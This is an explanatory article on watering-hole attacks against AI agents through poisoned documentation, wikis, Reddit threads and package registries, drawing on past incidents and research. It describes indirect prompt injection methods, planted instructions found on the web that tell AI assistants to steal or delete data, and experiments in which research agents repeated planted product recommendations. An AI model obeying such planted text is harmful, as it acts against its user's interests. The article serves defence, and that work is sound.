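# Watering-hole attacks on AI agents through trusted documentation, wikis and package pages

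## How agents use reference pages and how those pages can be poisoned

AI agents consult reference pages for facts or instructions while they work. A coding agent reads the documentation of the libraries it uses, and a research agent reads Wikipedia, Reddit and similar sites. Many agents use the same pages and act on what they read there. An attacker who alters one of these pages, or imitates it convincingly, can influence every agent that reads the altered or fake version. Security specialists know this pattern from attacks on human web users and call it a watering-hole attack. The attacker compromises a site that the intended victims already visit instead of approaching them directly.

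An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as web search, file editing and a command line, to carry out a task. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a cycle in which the model observes its environment, decides what to do next, and does it. The model then observes the result, and the cycle repeats. The kind of agent that NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* examines continues until the user's request is complete, and it has the same access to the machine as the signed-in user.

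### An ordinary task, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks an agent to add card payments to the shop's program. The software around the model first combines the agent maker's standing instructions, the owner's request and perhaps some of the existing code. This text is the start of the model's context, which grows with every step and contains all the text available to the model when it decides what to do next.

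The model has some knowledge of payment libraries from its training, but the libraries keep changing after training ends. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) cites the details of a newly released programming interface as a typical case where a model needs outside help. The model therefore generates a request for a web search, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the results to the context. The model then selects a result, and the software fetches the page and adds its text to the context in the same form as the owner's request.

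Payment companies expect AI agents to read their documentation. Stripe, for example, offers plain-text versions of its documentation pages for them. An earlier Stripe page, *Building with LLMs*, described an llms.txt file (a file that describes a website and its documentation for language models) that directs AI tools to those versions. It also said that the plain-text versions include material hidden on the ordinary pages, for instance behind a tab. This is a harmless convenience, but it means that a person who checks a page in a browser may not have seen everything the agent read.

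Some agents skip the search and use a documentation server, which delivers library documentation straight into the agent's context. Many of these servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools. One of them is Context7, from the software company Upstash. Anthropic's plugin listing for Context7 showed 417,801 installs. Upstash says the service detects which library the user is asking about, pulls the latest documentation and code examples, filters them by topic and places them in the model's input. The user never has to open a documentation page, which saves time but removes a chance to notice that a page looks odd.

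The documentation gives the library's name and a command to install it, and the agent runs the command. The request goes to a package registry, a public service such as npm or PyPI from which developers install packages by name. The registry returns whatever package currently holds that name. Installing a package can run its author's code before the shop's program uses the library. The agent then edits the shop's files, runs the tests, reads the errors and perhaps goes back to the documentation.

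By the end, text from a page the owner never saw has influenced which code runs on the owner's machine and what the shop's program does with customers' money. Nobody could have predicted the exact path because, as NVIDIA notes, the same request will probably take a different course each time.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell facts from instructions

A person reading a documentation page knows that its author is not their employer, but a language model receives the employer's request and the author's words as one continuous text. Attackers can exploit this through indirect prompt injection, in which they plant instructions in material that an agent reads in the normal course of its work, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The attack is called "indirect" because the attacker never interacts with the model.

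SQL injection is a similar problem that programmers have already solved. An attacker types text into a web form, and the database behind the form executes part of that text as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that it cannot mistake one for the other. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models allow no such fix. A model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as commands and the rest as data.

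To help agents tell outside text from instructions, developers put special markers around that text, train models to give priority to instructions from the user or the agent's maker, or run a detector over incoming pages. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from the published studies that these measures partly reduce the risk, but adds that the studies are hard to compare because they use different agents, attacks and criteria of success. Developers can also process outside text in a separate context that cannot alter the agent's core instructions. The same survey rates this as effective, but it makes the system more complex and the agent less able to combine what it learns from several sources.

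Opinions differ on how far better models will solve the problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a defence that relies on the model itself. OpenAI is more hopeful in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). Older models often obeyed blunt commands that someone had edited into a Wikipedia article, but newer ones are less easily manipulated, and OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human would. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of resistance. In its tests, models complied with planted instructions of the kind already found on live websites in at most 8% of cases. But almost all of those instructions were crude attempts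 to override the agent's task, so the figure is a poor guide to what a careful attacker could achieve. OpenAI reports that the most effective attacks now resemble the confidence tricks people play on each other.

Genuine documentation poses a further difficulty because it consists largely of instructions. Stripe even publishes files called skills, which its *Skills for agents* describes as "instructions that help AI agents". An agent that ignored every instruction on a page could not install the payment library. Agents have to follow some instructions and reject others, so they need to know where each one came from and how much authority to give it.

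Web browsers face a comparable task when a page loads a script from elsewhere, but the script usually comes from an explicit address over an encrypted connection, and the browser can restrict what the script can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that for agents, the origin of an instruction is hard to establish, and there is no dependable way to limit the authority of an instruction that the agent picks up during a task.

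David C therefore prefers to compare the language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a component with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable" and suggests that anyone who cannot tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use one for the job.

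### From human visitors to agents

Watering-hole attacks are named after predators that wait where their prey drinks. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term in its glossary entry *Watering Hole* as compromising legitimate websites to infect their visitors. The site is often one that a particular community uses, such as an industry or the people of a region, according to *Drive-by Compromise*, an entry in MITRE's widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques.

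For agents, the targeted community might be everyone whose program uses a certain payment library. As in a conventional watering-hole attack, one altered page can reach many victims. The attacker also sends no message to the agent or its user, so screening incoming email won't detect the attack.

An attack on an agent can work without a vulnerable browser or plugin. Ordinary sentences on the page may be enough, because the agent already has the tools and permissions that the attacker wants to use. In the usual attack that MITRE describes, the altered site runs a script in the visitor's browser to look for a vulnerable version of the browser or one of its plugins, and the attack proceeds if the script finds one. Keeping the browser up to date is a standard defence against this, but it doesn't protect an agent from instructions written in the page's text.

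Attackers also benefit from poisoning pages that agents already consult because planted text has no effect unless an agent retrieves it. Chang and colleagues found that malicious text with no special preparation never surfaced in response to natural questions. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) observed that agents may phrase their searches differently each time and still reach the same Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles.

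A trusted page can turn bad by four routes:

- An attacker compromises the page's host or a maintainer's account, and changes the genuine page at its genuine address.
- Someone contributes bad text through the normal editing route, as any member of the public can on a wiki or a forum.
- An attacker puts up a lookalike of the page or package under a similar name, for example on one of the near-identical domains that MITRE's *Stage Capabilities* mentions attackers buying.
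- The genuine page mentions a package or domain name that nobody owns, and an attacker registers it.

A defender who compares today's page with last month's copy has a good chance of spotting a hijacked account or a bad edit. The comparison does not help against an unowned name, because what the page points to changes while its text stays the same. Nor does it help against a lookalike, because the genuine page is intact and the agent is reading a different one.

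### Obeying an instruction and believing a falsehood

A poisoned page can do harm in two ways. The agent may follow a planted instruction and do something its user never asked for, such as sending the shop's secret payment key to a stranger. Or it may treat a planted falsehood as true in its work and repeat it in its answers. It then does what its user asked, but using wrong information. It might choose an unsafe setting because the page listed it as recommended, or advise the shop's owner to buy a product that does not exist.

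According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*, Google DeepMind researchers similarly distinguish hidden instructions from authoritative-sounding content that distorts an agent's reasoning. This distinction can blur in documentation, because a false package name in an install command is both a false statement about the library and something for the agent to execute.

The choice of defence depends partly on whether the attacker plants an instruction or a falsehood. A filter that searches pages for commands addressed to an AI may detect a planted instruction, but a planted falsehood looks like any other sentence of documentation. OpenAI observes that detecting a sophisticated attack becomes the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the context needed.

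Limits on an agent's actions have the opposite weakness to a filter. They can stop the payment key from leaving the machine, whatever the reason the agent tried to send it, but they do little about a false sentence in a research report, because the agent is permitted to write the report. Protecting the report requires controlling which pages the agent reads and which versions of them.

### The order of the defender's work

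The first step is to list the pages an agent relies on and the people who can change them, because every later check depends on that list. The next is to list the package and domain names on those pages and check who owns them. This guards against unowned names, which comparing old and new copies of a page cannot reveal. The ownership check should happen before anyone stores a copy of a page, because the copy will preserve any dangerous names in it.

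Defenders can use caching for some pages, so that the agent reads a stored copy instead of the live page. A cache alone only delays changes, good or bad, until the next refresh. Pinning fixes a page or package to one exact version that somebody has reviewed. This takes effort, and pinned versions become outdated, so few defenders will pin everything. For live pages, they have to weigh reputation, which is indirect evidence such as a domain's age or a package's download count, some of which an attacker can fake.

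The last measures are testing the agent on deliberately poisoned pages, kept off the public web, to see how it behaves when the earlier measures miss something, and containment, which limits what it can do when that happens. NVIDIA recommends that designers assume an attacker can control the model's output, and therefore everything the agent does afterwards. For the online shop, that would mean running the agent on an isolated machine with restricted network access, a payment key that only works in test mode, and no customer records.

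## What past watering-hole and typosquatting incidents show

Attackers poisoned trusted pages for years before agents began to read them. In the best-documented cases, they hacked websites, bought a domain from its owner, or registered package names that others would install by mistake. Buying a domain is a fifth route, in addition to the four already listed, because the buyer doesn't need to break in or create a lookalike.

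### Altered websites

The security company RSA did much to popularise the term "watering hole" with its 2012 report *Lions at the Watering Hole*, on a campaign it named VOHO. In June and July of that year, attackers altered several websites with a regional or professional readership, including the sites of a Massachusetts bank and a Maryland local government. A script on the altered pages sent visitors to another hacked site, which tried to exploit flaws in their software and install a remote-control program. RSA counted more than 32,000 redirected machines from over 700 organisations in about a month. Roughly 12% of those machines downloaded the attackers' files.

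The next well-known victim was iPhoneDevSDK, a forum for people who write iPhone apps. Its owner, Ian Sefferman, said in MacRumors' *iPhoneDevSDK Details What Led to Apple, Facebook Hacking* (2013) that the attackers took over a single administrator's account and used it to insert a script into the forum's theme, the template behind its pages. The script sent browsers to a second site, which exploited a flaw that Oracle had not yet fixed in its Java plug-in. Facebook (2013) said that malware from the forum had infected the laptops of a handful of its employees, even though the laptops were fully updated and had current antivirus software. Apple reported infections on a limited number of its Macs.

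Judging by the available dates, the attack lasted between nine days and almost eight weeks. Romang's *Facebook, Apple & Twitter Watering Hole Attack Additional Informations* reconstructs a timeline from public archives and scanning services. An archived copy of the forum from 7 December 2012 was clean, a copy from 15 January 2013 contained the script, and the malicious site was down by 24 January. Sefferman believed the attacker ended the operation on 30 January.

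Facebook's security team found the infection after noticing a suspicious domain in the company's DNS logs, which list the domains its machines look up, according to Threatpost's *Facebook Says Employee Laptops Compromised in ‘Sophisticated’ Attack*. The team traced it to one laptop, found a malicious file there, and searched the rest of the company for other infected machines. Oracle released a fix on 1 February, apparently after the attacker had already left. Sefferman, who owned the poisoned site, told Threatpost that Facebook, other companies and the police had not contacted him until the day before he went public on 20 February.

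Twitter's connection took longer to establish. It had announced on 1 February that intruders might have reached up to 250,000 accounts, but researchers could then point only to the matching dates. In 2015 Kaspersky named Twitter, Microsoft, Apple and Facebook as victims of one group, which had also altered several other forums, including one for users of Fedora, a version of Linux. Romang found that a member of the Fedora forum had asked about an unfamiliar script in July 2012 and that a scan from 22 October recorded the same code, so the script was apparently still there three months after the member noticed it.

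The attack on Polish banks that came to light in February 2017 went through the website of their regulator, the Polish Financial Supervision Authority. According to BadCyber's *Several Polish banks hacked, information stolen by unknown attackers*, someone had slightly changed one of the site's script files so that it loaded an external script. The external script was present for almost four months, from 7 October 2016 until 2 February 2017.

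The attackers' choice of victims probably helped them stay hidden for so long. Symantec's *Attackers target dozens of global banks with new malware* (2017) reports that the attack code was set to infect only visitors from about 150 internet addresses, which belonged to 104 organisations, mostly banks, in 31 countries. Help Net Security's *Banks around the world targeted in watering hole attacks* reports that the same attackers had also used websites belonging to Mexico's banking commission and a state-owned bank in Uruguay.

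One Polish bank eventually found unfamiliar malware on a few workstations and sent the technical traces to other banks, some of which found the same infection. The regulator's site went offline on 2 February, and Security Affairs' *Symantec blames North Korean Lazarus APT group for recent attacks on banks* says the authorities shut down the regulator's whole network to stop the malware spreading and secure evidence. Investigators found no sign that money had been stolen, although some banks identified large encrypted data transfers leaving their networks. The number of victims is often overstated. BAE Systems' *Lazarus & Watering-hole Attacks* (2017) cites BadCyber as saying that over 20 commercial banks had been confirmed as victims, but BadCyber's article says only that at least a few of Poland's twenty-odd commercial banks had confirmed an infection.

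The polyfill.io domain supplied a script that gives older browsers features they lack. Websites loaded the script from the domain, so each visitor's browser ran whatever the domain supplied at that moment. The case began in February 2024, when Funnull, which Cloudflare calls "a relatively unknown company", bought the domain. Cloudflare, whose network carries the traffic of millions of websites, was worried enough to set up its own copy of the script that month. The project's original author also warned of the danger.

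Cloudflare's records show related malicious code from 8 June. The security company Sansec made the attack public on 25 June in *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024). Under certain conditions, the script sent visitors to betting sites. Cloudflare rewrote polyfill.io links on its customers' pages to point to the clean copy. This happened automatically for sites on its free plan, and other customers could turn it on with one click. By 27 June the domain registrar Namecheap had put the domain on hold, so the known harmful period lasted less than three weeks.

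Sansec's figure of 100,000 sites was too low. *Web Supply Chain Attack Explained* (2026), by the security vendor cside, explains that 100,000 was the most results the researchers' search tool would return. cside searched past that limit and found more than 490,000 sites, while the internet-scanning company Censys counted 384,773 affected hosts on 2 July 2024. These totals measure how many sites linked to the script, not how many visitors it redirected. *Polyfill.io Infrastructure Takeover Leading to Malware Distribution*, by the open-source foundation CNCF, notes that whoever controlled the domain could have run any JavaScript in those visitors' browsers, so the damage could have been worse.

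### Misspelled and unclaimed package names

Attackers can also use package registries, because anyone can register an unclaimed name and wait for people to install the package. Typosquatting means registering a name that closely resembles a trusted one. Nikolai Tschacher, a student at the University of Hamburg, measured its effectiveness in his 2016 thesis, *Typosquatting in Programming Language Package Managers*. He uploaded about 200 harmless packages to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registries for Python, JavaScript and Ruby. When installed, each package notified a university computer and warned the user about the mistake. More than 17,000 machines ran his code, about 45,000 times in total.

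Some of Tschacher's most successful package names were not misspellings. One was urllib2, a module that came with Python at the time and needed no installation. People who tried to install it from PyPI had typed the name they intended but were wrong about where the module came from.

A real attack followed on npm in July 2017. The genuine package cross-env helps developers set environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts and often include passwords and access keys. An attacker published a package called crossenv, without the hyphen, along with several dozen other imitations. Installing crossenv also installed the real cross-env, so everything appeared to work, but crossenv sent the victim's environment variables to the attacker. It was available from 19 July until 1 August, when a developer reported it on Twitter and npm removed it and the other imitations.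 npm reported about 700 downloads of crossenv. Most came from automated services that copy every new package, and npm estimated that at most 50 were real installations.

In *Dependency Confusion* (2021), the security researcher Alex Birsan described a way to reach victims who had made no typing error. Many companies write packages for internal use and keep them in a private registry. Birsan found the names of such packages in code that companies had made public, and registered the names that were still unclaimed on the public registries. Some companies' installation tools checked both registries and chose the public package when it had the higher version number. His code ran inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple and Microsoft, and sent back just enough information to identify each machine. Like Tschacher's work, and unlike the crossenv attack, this was a demonstration. Birsan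 had permission through the companies' reward programmes or by private agreement, and the companies corrected their settings after he reported the problem.

### Lessons for a defender

A link keeps working after the domain behind it changes owner. Funnull owned polyfill.io for about four months before the first malicious code in Cloudflare's records, while hundreds of thousands of sites left their links in place despite warnings. ITPro's *Millions of sites could've been exposed* reports that nearly 500,000 hosts still referred to polyfill.io after the domain went offline. Anyone who approves a reference page for an agent is trusting its current owner, and needs some way to find out when the owner changes. Endorsements on the page can't replace that check. The polyfill.io website claimed that Cloudflare recommended the service, which Cloudflare denies, and the new owner ignored requests to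 remove the claim.

Developers make attractive targets because other people run their code. Threatpost suggested that the attackers who compromised iPhoneDevSDK may have wanted a foothold in popular mobile apps more than access to Apple or Facebook. The crossenv attacker targeted the access keys on developers' machines. A coding agent often works on the same source code with the same keys, so attackers have the same reasons to target it.

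How long a compromise lasts does not reliably predict how many people it reaches. VOHO redirected tens of thousands of machines in about a month, while crossenv caught at most 50 victims in two weeks. The crossenv attack worked only when somebody left out a hyphen, whereas VOHO put anyone who opened an altered page at risk. A monthly review is too slow for agents that read live pages. Checks of the polyfill.io script on the first of June and the first of July, for example, would have missed the entire harmful period.

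Even an inspection at the right time can miss an attack. The attackers in the Polish case ignored nearly everyone outside their list of addresses, and the polyfill.io script redirected only some visitors. Romang describes another set of attacks from 2012 in which the script checked each visitor's browser and loaded the harmful part only for certain versions of Internet Explorer. Security researchers use the term "cloaking" for serving different versions of a page to different visitors. A defender who opens a page in an office browser and finds nothing wrong has learned little about what an agent running on a server elsewhere will receive.

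Waiting for a warning from whoever runs the page is also unwise. The first alarm came from Facebook's own staff in the iPhoneDevSDK case, from a bank in the Polish one, from an outside security company for polyfill.io and from a developer for crossenv. Registries have the same limitation, since npm took down the crossenv packages only after someone reported them, so a package's continued listing is weak evidence that it is safe. Facebook could investigate because it had kept records of the domains its machines contacted, and an agent's operator needs similar records of the pages the agent fetched and the packages it installed.

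### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Most of the older watering-hole attacks needed a flaw in a browser plug-in. AttackersSed Java against Apple and Facebook, and Silverlight and Flash against the banks. Exploits for unknown flaws are expensive, and Threatpost observed that they lose most of their value once somebody discovers them, so attackers use them sparingly. Attackers who plant text for an agent avoid that expense.

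Planted text is less dependable than an exploit, however. Working exploit code usually succeeds on any machine with the right flaw, while a model may ignore a planted instruction, as the models that Khodayari and colleagues tested usually did. Google notes that in the past, even an AI system that fell for an attack often could not carry out the harmful action reliably, but it expects this protection to weaken as systems become more capable.

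Typing errors also matter less, because an agent usually copies a package name from a page or produces it from memory. The closest precedent is urllib2, which people requested because of a false belief rather than a typo. Slopsquatting exploits the same kind of mistake in language models by registering package names they tend to invent.

The polyfill.io attack is the closest of these cases to an attack on an agent in two respects: the browsers had no flaw, and their users had made no mistake. Each browser fetched a script from an address the website's owner had chosen and ran it as designed. An agent that reads an approved documentation page and runs the install command is in much the same position, except that it also has to decide which parts of the page to act on.

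Attacks on agents may be harder to detect. Facebook's investigators found a strange domain and a malicious file, and the Polish banks found programs that nobody recognised. An agent that sends a secret key to an attacker may leave similar traces in a network log, but one that only repeats in a report a false statement it has read leaves no such traces.

### Planted instructions on the live web

Google searched for attacks on AI agents in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. The researchers first looked for familiar phrases, such as commands for an AI to ignore its instructions. Gemini, Google's language model, then classified each suspicious passage by its purpose and by whether it fit the page's subject, and people reviewed the results. This filtering was needed because most of the initial matches came from harmless material, such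 as research papers and articles about prompt injection.

Much of what remained was mischief or self-promotion. Some site owners hid text telling visiting AI assistants to change their tone. Others wanted an assistant to add useful context to its summary or to recommend their business over competitors. Some tried to keep AI systems away, including one who lured them to a page that never finishes loading, apparently to waste their resources.

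Google classed two kinds of instruction as malicious. A small number aimed to steal data, and the example Google describes looked like a website author's experiment. Others told the assistant to destroy data, in one case by deleting every file on the user's machine, though Google thought this unlikely to succeed. It found no significant use of the more advanced techniques that security researchers published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This shows growing interest, but Google gives no page count, so it is unclear how common the attacks are.

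The security company Forcepoint reached a similar view. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint saw the same templates for planted instructions on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling rather than isolated experiments.

These findings are only indirectly relevant to watering-hole attacks. In most of Google's examples, the website's author appears to have planted the instruction, and Google describes no case in which an outsider altered someone else's documentation to reach the agents that rely on it. The method would also miss many such cases, because it depends on known phrases and so cannot find planted falsehoods, and because Common Crawl leaves out most social media and any site that requires a login or blocks crawlers. A planted instruction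 in an archive is evidence of an attempt, but it may never have reached an agent or influenced one.

Most of the evidence that poisoned reference pages can steer agents comes from experiments rather than past incidents, including those of Chang and colleagues and of Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov. The researchers chose the pages, the questions and the planted text, so their success rates show what is possible under those conditions but don't measure how often real attacks happen. Compromised software packages are a more immediate danger because an attacker doesn't need to target agents to affect them. When someone takes over a package such as axios, a popular JavaScript library on npm, an agent that installs the bad version runs the same code as a human developer would.

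## Listing the pages an agent relies on and who can change them

The best way to list an agent's reference pages is to take them from its own logs. The shop's owner could probably name the payment company's documentation from memory, but not the Reddit thread that the agent found while looking up an error message.

For each page, the list should give the address, how often the agent reads it, who can edit it and who reviews the edits. It should also note what the agent can do after reading the page, because a false statement can cause more damage when the agent has command-line access than when it only writes summaries.

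### Recording what the agent reads

Every request and reply passes through the software around the model, so that software should log every page the agent retrieves. A list of only the cited sources would be too short, because an agent can take a claim from a page without citing it. Zhang and colleagues recorded every address that three research agents retrieved, cited or not. One agent, OmniThink, retrieved user-generated pages 244 times and cited them 81 times.

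The list needs separate entries for search results, because a search service returns a short extract from each page and an agent may rely on the extract without opening the page. The agents in the study normally did this with Reddit, which blocks the simple requests they use to fetch pages. Reddit supplied more than half of the user-generated pages that each agent retrieved, but a log of opened pages would have missed almost all of the Reddit pages.

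For a documentation server, the log should identify the library as well as the server, since one server supplies documentation for many libraries. For a package, it should give the exact version the agent installed. If an address redirects the agent, the final address matters most, because whoever controls that address can change the text the agent reads.

Storing the time of each visit also lets the operator look up later which tasks read a page while it was poisoned. A hash of the text shows whether the page changed between visits. Fetching the page from another network at about the same time and comparing the hashes can also reveal cloaking. The hash should cover only the main text, because adverts and dates change constantly and would cause false alarms.

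### Counting how often a page recurs

Some pages come up once and never again, while others come up for almost every question on a subject. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a page's recurrence, which they calculate separately for each agent:

> recurrence = number of related questions for which the agent retrieves the page ÷ total number of related questions

Recurrence ranges from 0 to 1. One group of questions in the study used 11 different wordings to ask how a Roomba vacuum cleaner compares with a Dyson. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11, so its recurrence was 11 ÷ 11, or 1. A page retrieved for two of them would have scored 2 ÷ 11, or about 0.18. OmniThink used only the text that accompanies a video, such as its title and description. Someone who could edit that text could therefore have changed what the agent read for any of the 11 wordings.

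Each question counts once, even if the agent returns to the page several times while answering it. Before counting, the operator should merge different addresses for the same page, such as its mobile version or a link with a tracking code, because one important page may otherwise look like several minor ones.

The operator also has to decide which questions are related. A group that covers everything the agent has done will make most pages look rare. For the online shop, a sensible group could be "tasks that involve card payments". If the logs contain only a few such tasks, the operator can write several versions of a typical request and run the agent on each. The researchers similarly had a language model reword each of their starting questions ten times.

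A list of pages that another agent relies on is only a partial substitute for a list made from your own. Two of the agents in the study, STORM and Co-STORM, used the same search service and language model. STORM had 163 user-generated pages that came up for at least two questions in a group, and Co-STORM had 54, but only 37 pages were on both lists.

Recurrence measures how many questions a page can affect. It doesn't show whether the agent believes the page or uses it in an answer. It can also change as search results change. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how quickly the results change, so an operator should repeat the count regularly.

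### How much agents rely on pages that anyone can edit

To find out how often research agents use such pages, Zhang and colleagues assembled 4,334 questions on 199 topics and sampled 176 of them, in 11 groups. The sample included questions about cancelling broadband, choosing antivirus software, investing in cryptocurrency and finding a restaurant. They ran all 176 through STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, three open-source agents that search the web and write a report with citations. They also put the questions to two commercial products, OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research, but could see only the citations for those.

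User-generated content made up 16.7% to 23.4% of the pages that the open-source agents retrieved. It made up 12.1% of Gemini's citations and 0.4% of OpenAI's, or only three such pages in 176 reports. OpenAI's agent may avoid these pages, or it may read them but cite other sources, and citations alone don't show which.

The researchers counted only eight large platforms, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia. They left out company support forums and smaller wikis, so the true share of pages that outsiders can write on was probably higher. Reddit dominated the results. Wikipedia and four other platforms together supplied less than a tenth of the user-generated pages that each open-source agent retrieved, though questions about history or science might well have produced a different mixture.

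In at least 10 of the 11 groups, each open-source agent retrieved the same user-generated page for two or more questions. Questions about cancelling a subscription produced the most of these recurring pages, and questions about weight-loss supplements produced almost none, perhaps because health authorities' websites dominated the search results. Gemini cited one YouTube video for 19 of the 33 questions about the internet provider Xfinity, so the video's recurrence was at least 0.58. It could be higher, because Gemini may have retrieved the video for other questions without citing it.

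### Exposure and uptake

The researchers then tested what would happen if someone added a short promotional text to one of the recurring pages. They simulated the edit with software that sat between the agent and the search service, so they didn't have to post anything on the live web. If the search results included the chosen page, the software added about 13 words to that page's extract; otherwise it changed nothing. The added words recommended a product, service or business that the researchers had invented, so any mention of it in the final report had to come from the planted text.

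The attack succeeded when the agent received the altered page (exposure) and then named the invented product in its report (uptake). The study measures uptake as a share of the runs with exposure, so multiplying the two rates gives the success rate across all runs. Co-STORM received the altered page in 60.6% of runs and named the product in 50.6% of those, so the attack succeeded in about 30.7% of all runs.

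| Agent | User-generated share of retrieved pages | User-generated share of citations | Exposure | Uptake | Success across all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 16.7% | 16.9% | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 18.7% | 18.6% | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 23.4% | 18.9% | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | not visible | 12.1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
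| OpenAI Deep Research | not visible | 0.4% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The study's most prominent figure, 38% to 51%, measures only uptake. The attack's success rate across all runs was lower, at 22% to 37%. Indicator's *How to poison AI research agents* quotes a similar range, 20% to 40%, from Harold Triedman, one of the researchers.

No report named the invented product unless the agent had received the altered page, so controlling what the agent reads would have prevented the harm. But the operator must know which pages to control, and controlling one page may not be enough. When the researchers altered every page from a single subreddit or similar section of a site, exposure rose from 76.2% to 90.3% for STORM and from 57.4% to 86.4% for OmniThink. Recurrence is therefore worth calculating for a whole subreddit as well as for each thread, since the same people can post in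 all its threads.

The attack still sometimes worked when agents read more of a page. In another test, the agents received whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. These words made up at most 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved, but the attack succeeded in 18% to 31% of runs.

Whether the agents used the planted text depended partly on their design and partly on the subject. Co-STORM put every altered extract it received into its working notes, while OmniThink kept only the passages that most closely matched each section of its report, which filtered out some of the planted text. Once exposed, the agents recommended an invented roadside-assistance company in 45% to 100% of runs, but an invented cryptocurrency in no more than 30%. The researchers suspect that the model was more sceptical of an unknown currency.

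These rates are a poor guide to how often a current agent would be fooled. All three open-source agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, and newer models may be harder to fool. The researchers could not test the commercial products end to end without publishing poisoned text on the live web, which they considered unethical. They also did not model moderation, so every planted sentence was still there when the agent reached the page. On Reddit, a moderator might have deleted such a sentence before any search engine indexed it.

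The researchers also chose questions that favoured the attack, on subjects where people value strangers' advice and manipulation would benefit an attacker. None of the question groups involved programming, so the study does not show how often a coding agent would read user-generated pages or whether it would run a command found on one. The study has stronger evidence that agents return to the same few pages, and an operator can look for that pattern in an agent's logs without planting any content.

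### Real attempts in supplement communities

In June 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, announced that companies were trying to influence AI search through their forum. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the companies sold peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators banned new standalone posts on either subject and, according to TechSpot's *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, moved the discussion into weekly threads.

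404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes one suspected attempt. Someone asked for advice about cholesterol and included screenshots from a dose-tracking app. After other people had replied, the poster added a link to the app. The moderators believed the app's makers were responsible and eventually deleted the thread. The late edit is the most useful detail for a defender, because anyone who approved the thread on its first day would not have seen the link.

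These reports show that companies are trying to influence agents through forums, but not that any agent changed its answer as a result. To estimate the possible effect, Zhang and colleagues collected 460 questions based on real Reddit posts about supplements with little evidence behind them, and tested Co-STORM with an invented compound. The agent received the planted text for 99 questions and recommended the compound in 46 of the 460 reports (10%).

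Uptake was 46.5%, close to Co-STORM's rate in the main experiment, but exposure was 21.5%, compared with 60.6%. The researchers attribute the lower rates to the greater variety of the questions. So an agent that handles many unrelated requests will tend to have fewer pages that recur often, although a page that matters to only a tenth of the agent's users can still harm them.

### Who can edit wikis and forums

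Anyone can edit the vast majority of Wikipedia's articles, without an account, and readers see the change at once. Wikipedia's protection policy generally forbids administrators to restrict an article before any disruption has occurred. The fact that many agents read an article is therefore no reason to expect protection. After disruption, administrators can choose between several restrictions:

- Pending changes protection lets anyone edit, but hides edits by new and unregistered users from most readers until a reviewer accepts them, usually within several hours.
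- Semi-protection limits editing to accounts that are at least four days old and have made at least ten edits.
- Extended confirmed protection raises the requirement to 30 days and 500 edits.
- Full protection allows only administrators to edit.

Semi-protection stops casual vandals but not someone willing to wait four days. Pending changes protection looks more useful for agents, because readers without an account see only the last accepted version. However, according to Wikipedia's pending changes caveats in 2024, the interface that search engines use always returned the newest version, even if no reviewer had approved it. An agent that gets Wikipedia text through a search engine may therefore see an edit that its operator can't see when viewing the same article in a browser. Operators should test which version their search tool returns.

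Review on Wikipedia also catches obvious damage better than believable falsehoods. The protection policy gives plausible-sounding misinformation as an example of what reviewers of pending changes find hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues mention an extreme case from the Chinese edition, where one editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for more than a decade.

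Part of an article's text may come from a template, a block that many articles share. One edit to a template changes every article that uses it, so Wikipedia lets only administrators and a group of approved editors edit the most widely used ones. An operator who depends heavily on one article should check who can edit its templates as well as who can edit the article itself.

On a forum such as Reddit, members can add comments but can't rewrite other people's. Volunteer moderators usually review comments after they appear, and standards differ between communities. Zhang and colleagues cite research which found that highly organised subreddits corrected misinformation more often, while others repeatedly voted for unreliable content. The list should therefore name the specific subreddit.

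Moderators cannot remove everything an agent might misuse. Tingwei Zhang told 404 Media that a planted restaurant recommendation is hard to distinguish from a real customer's. Reddit replied that it has 20 years of experience detecting manipulation and will require suspicious automated accounts to prove a human is behind them. That may reduce mass posting by bots, but an employee could still pass the test and recommend their company's product.

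### Who can edit package pages and vendor documentation

Only the publisher can change a package's page on npm. npm's *About package README files* explains that the page displays the README file inside the package, and that the text changes only when the publisher releases a new version. An outsider cannot edit the page directly, as they could on a wiki, and would have to take over the publisher's account or persuade the publisher to accept a change.

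This arrangement helps with record-keeping, because the version number shows whether the text could have changed. But the page is not independent evidence that the package is safe, since the same person controls both. npm recommends that publishers include installation instructions in the file, and an agent that follows them trusts the publisher on what to run.

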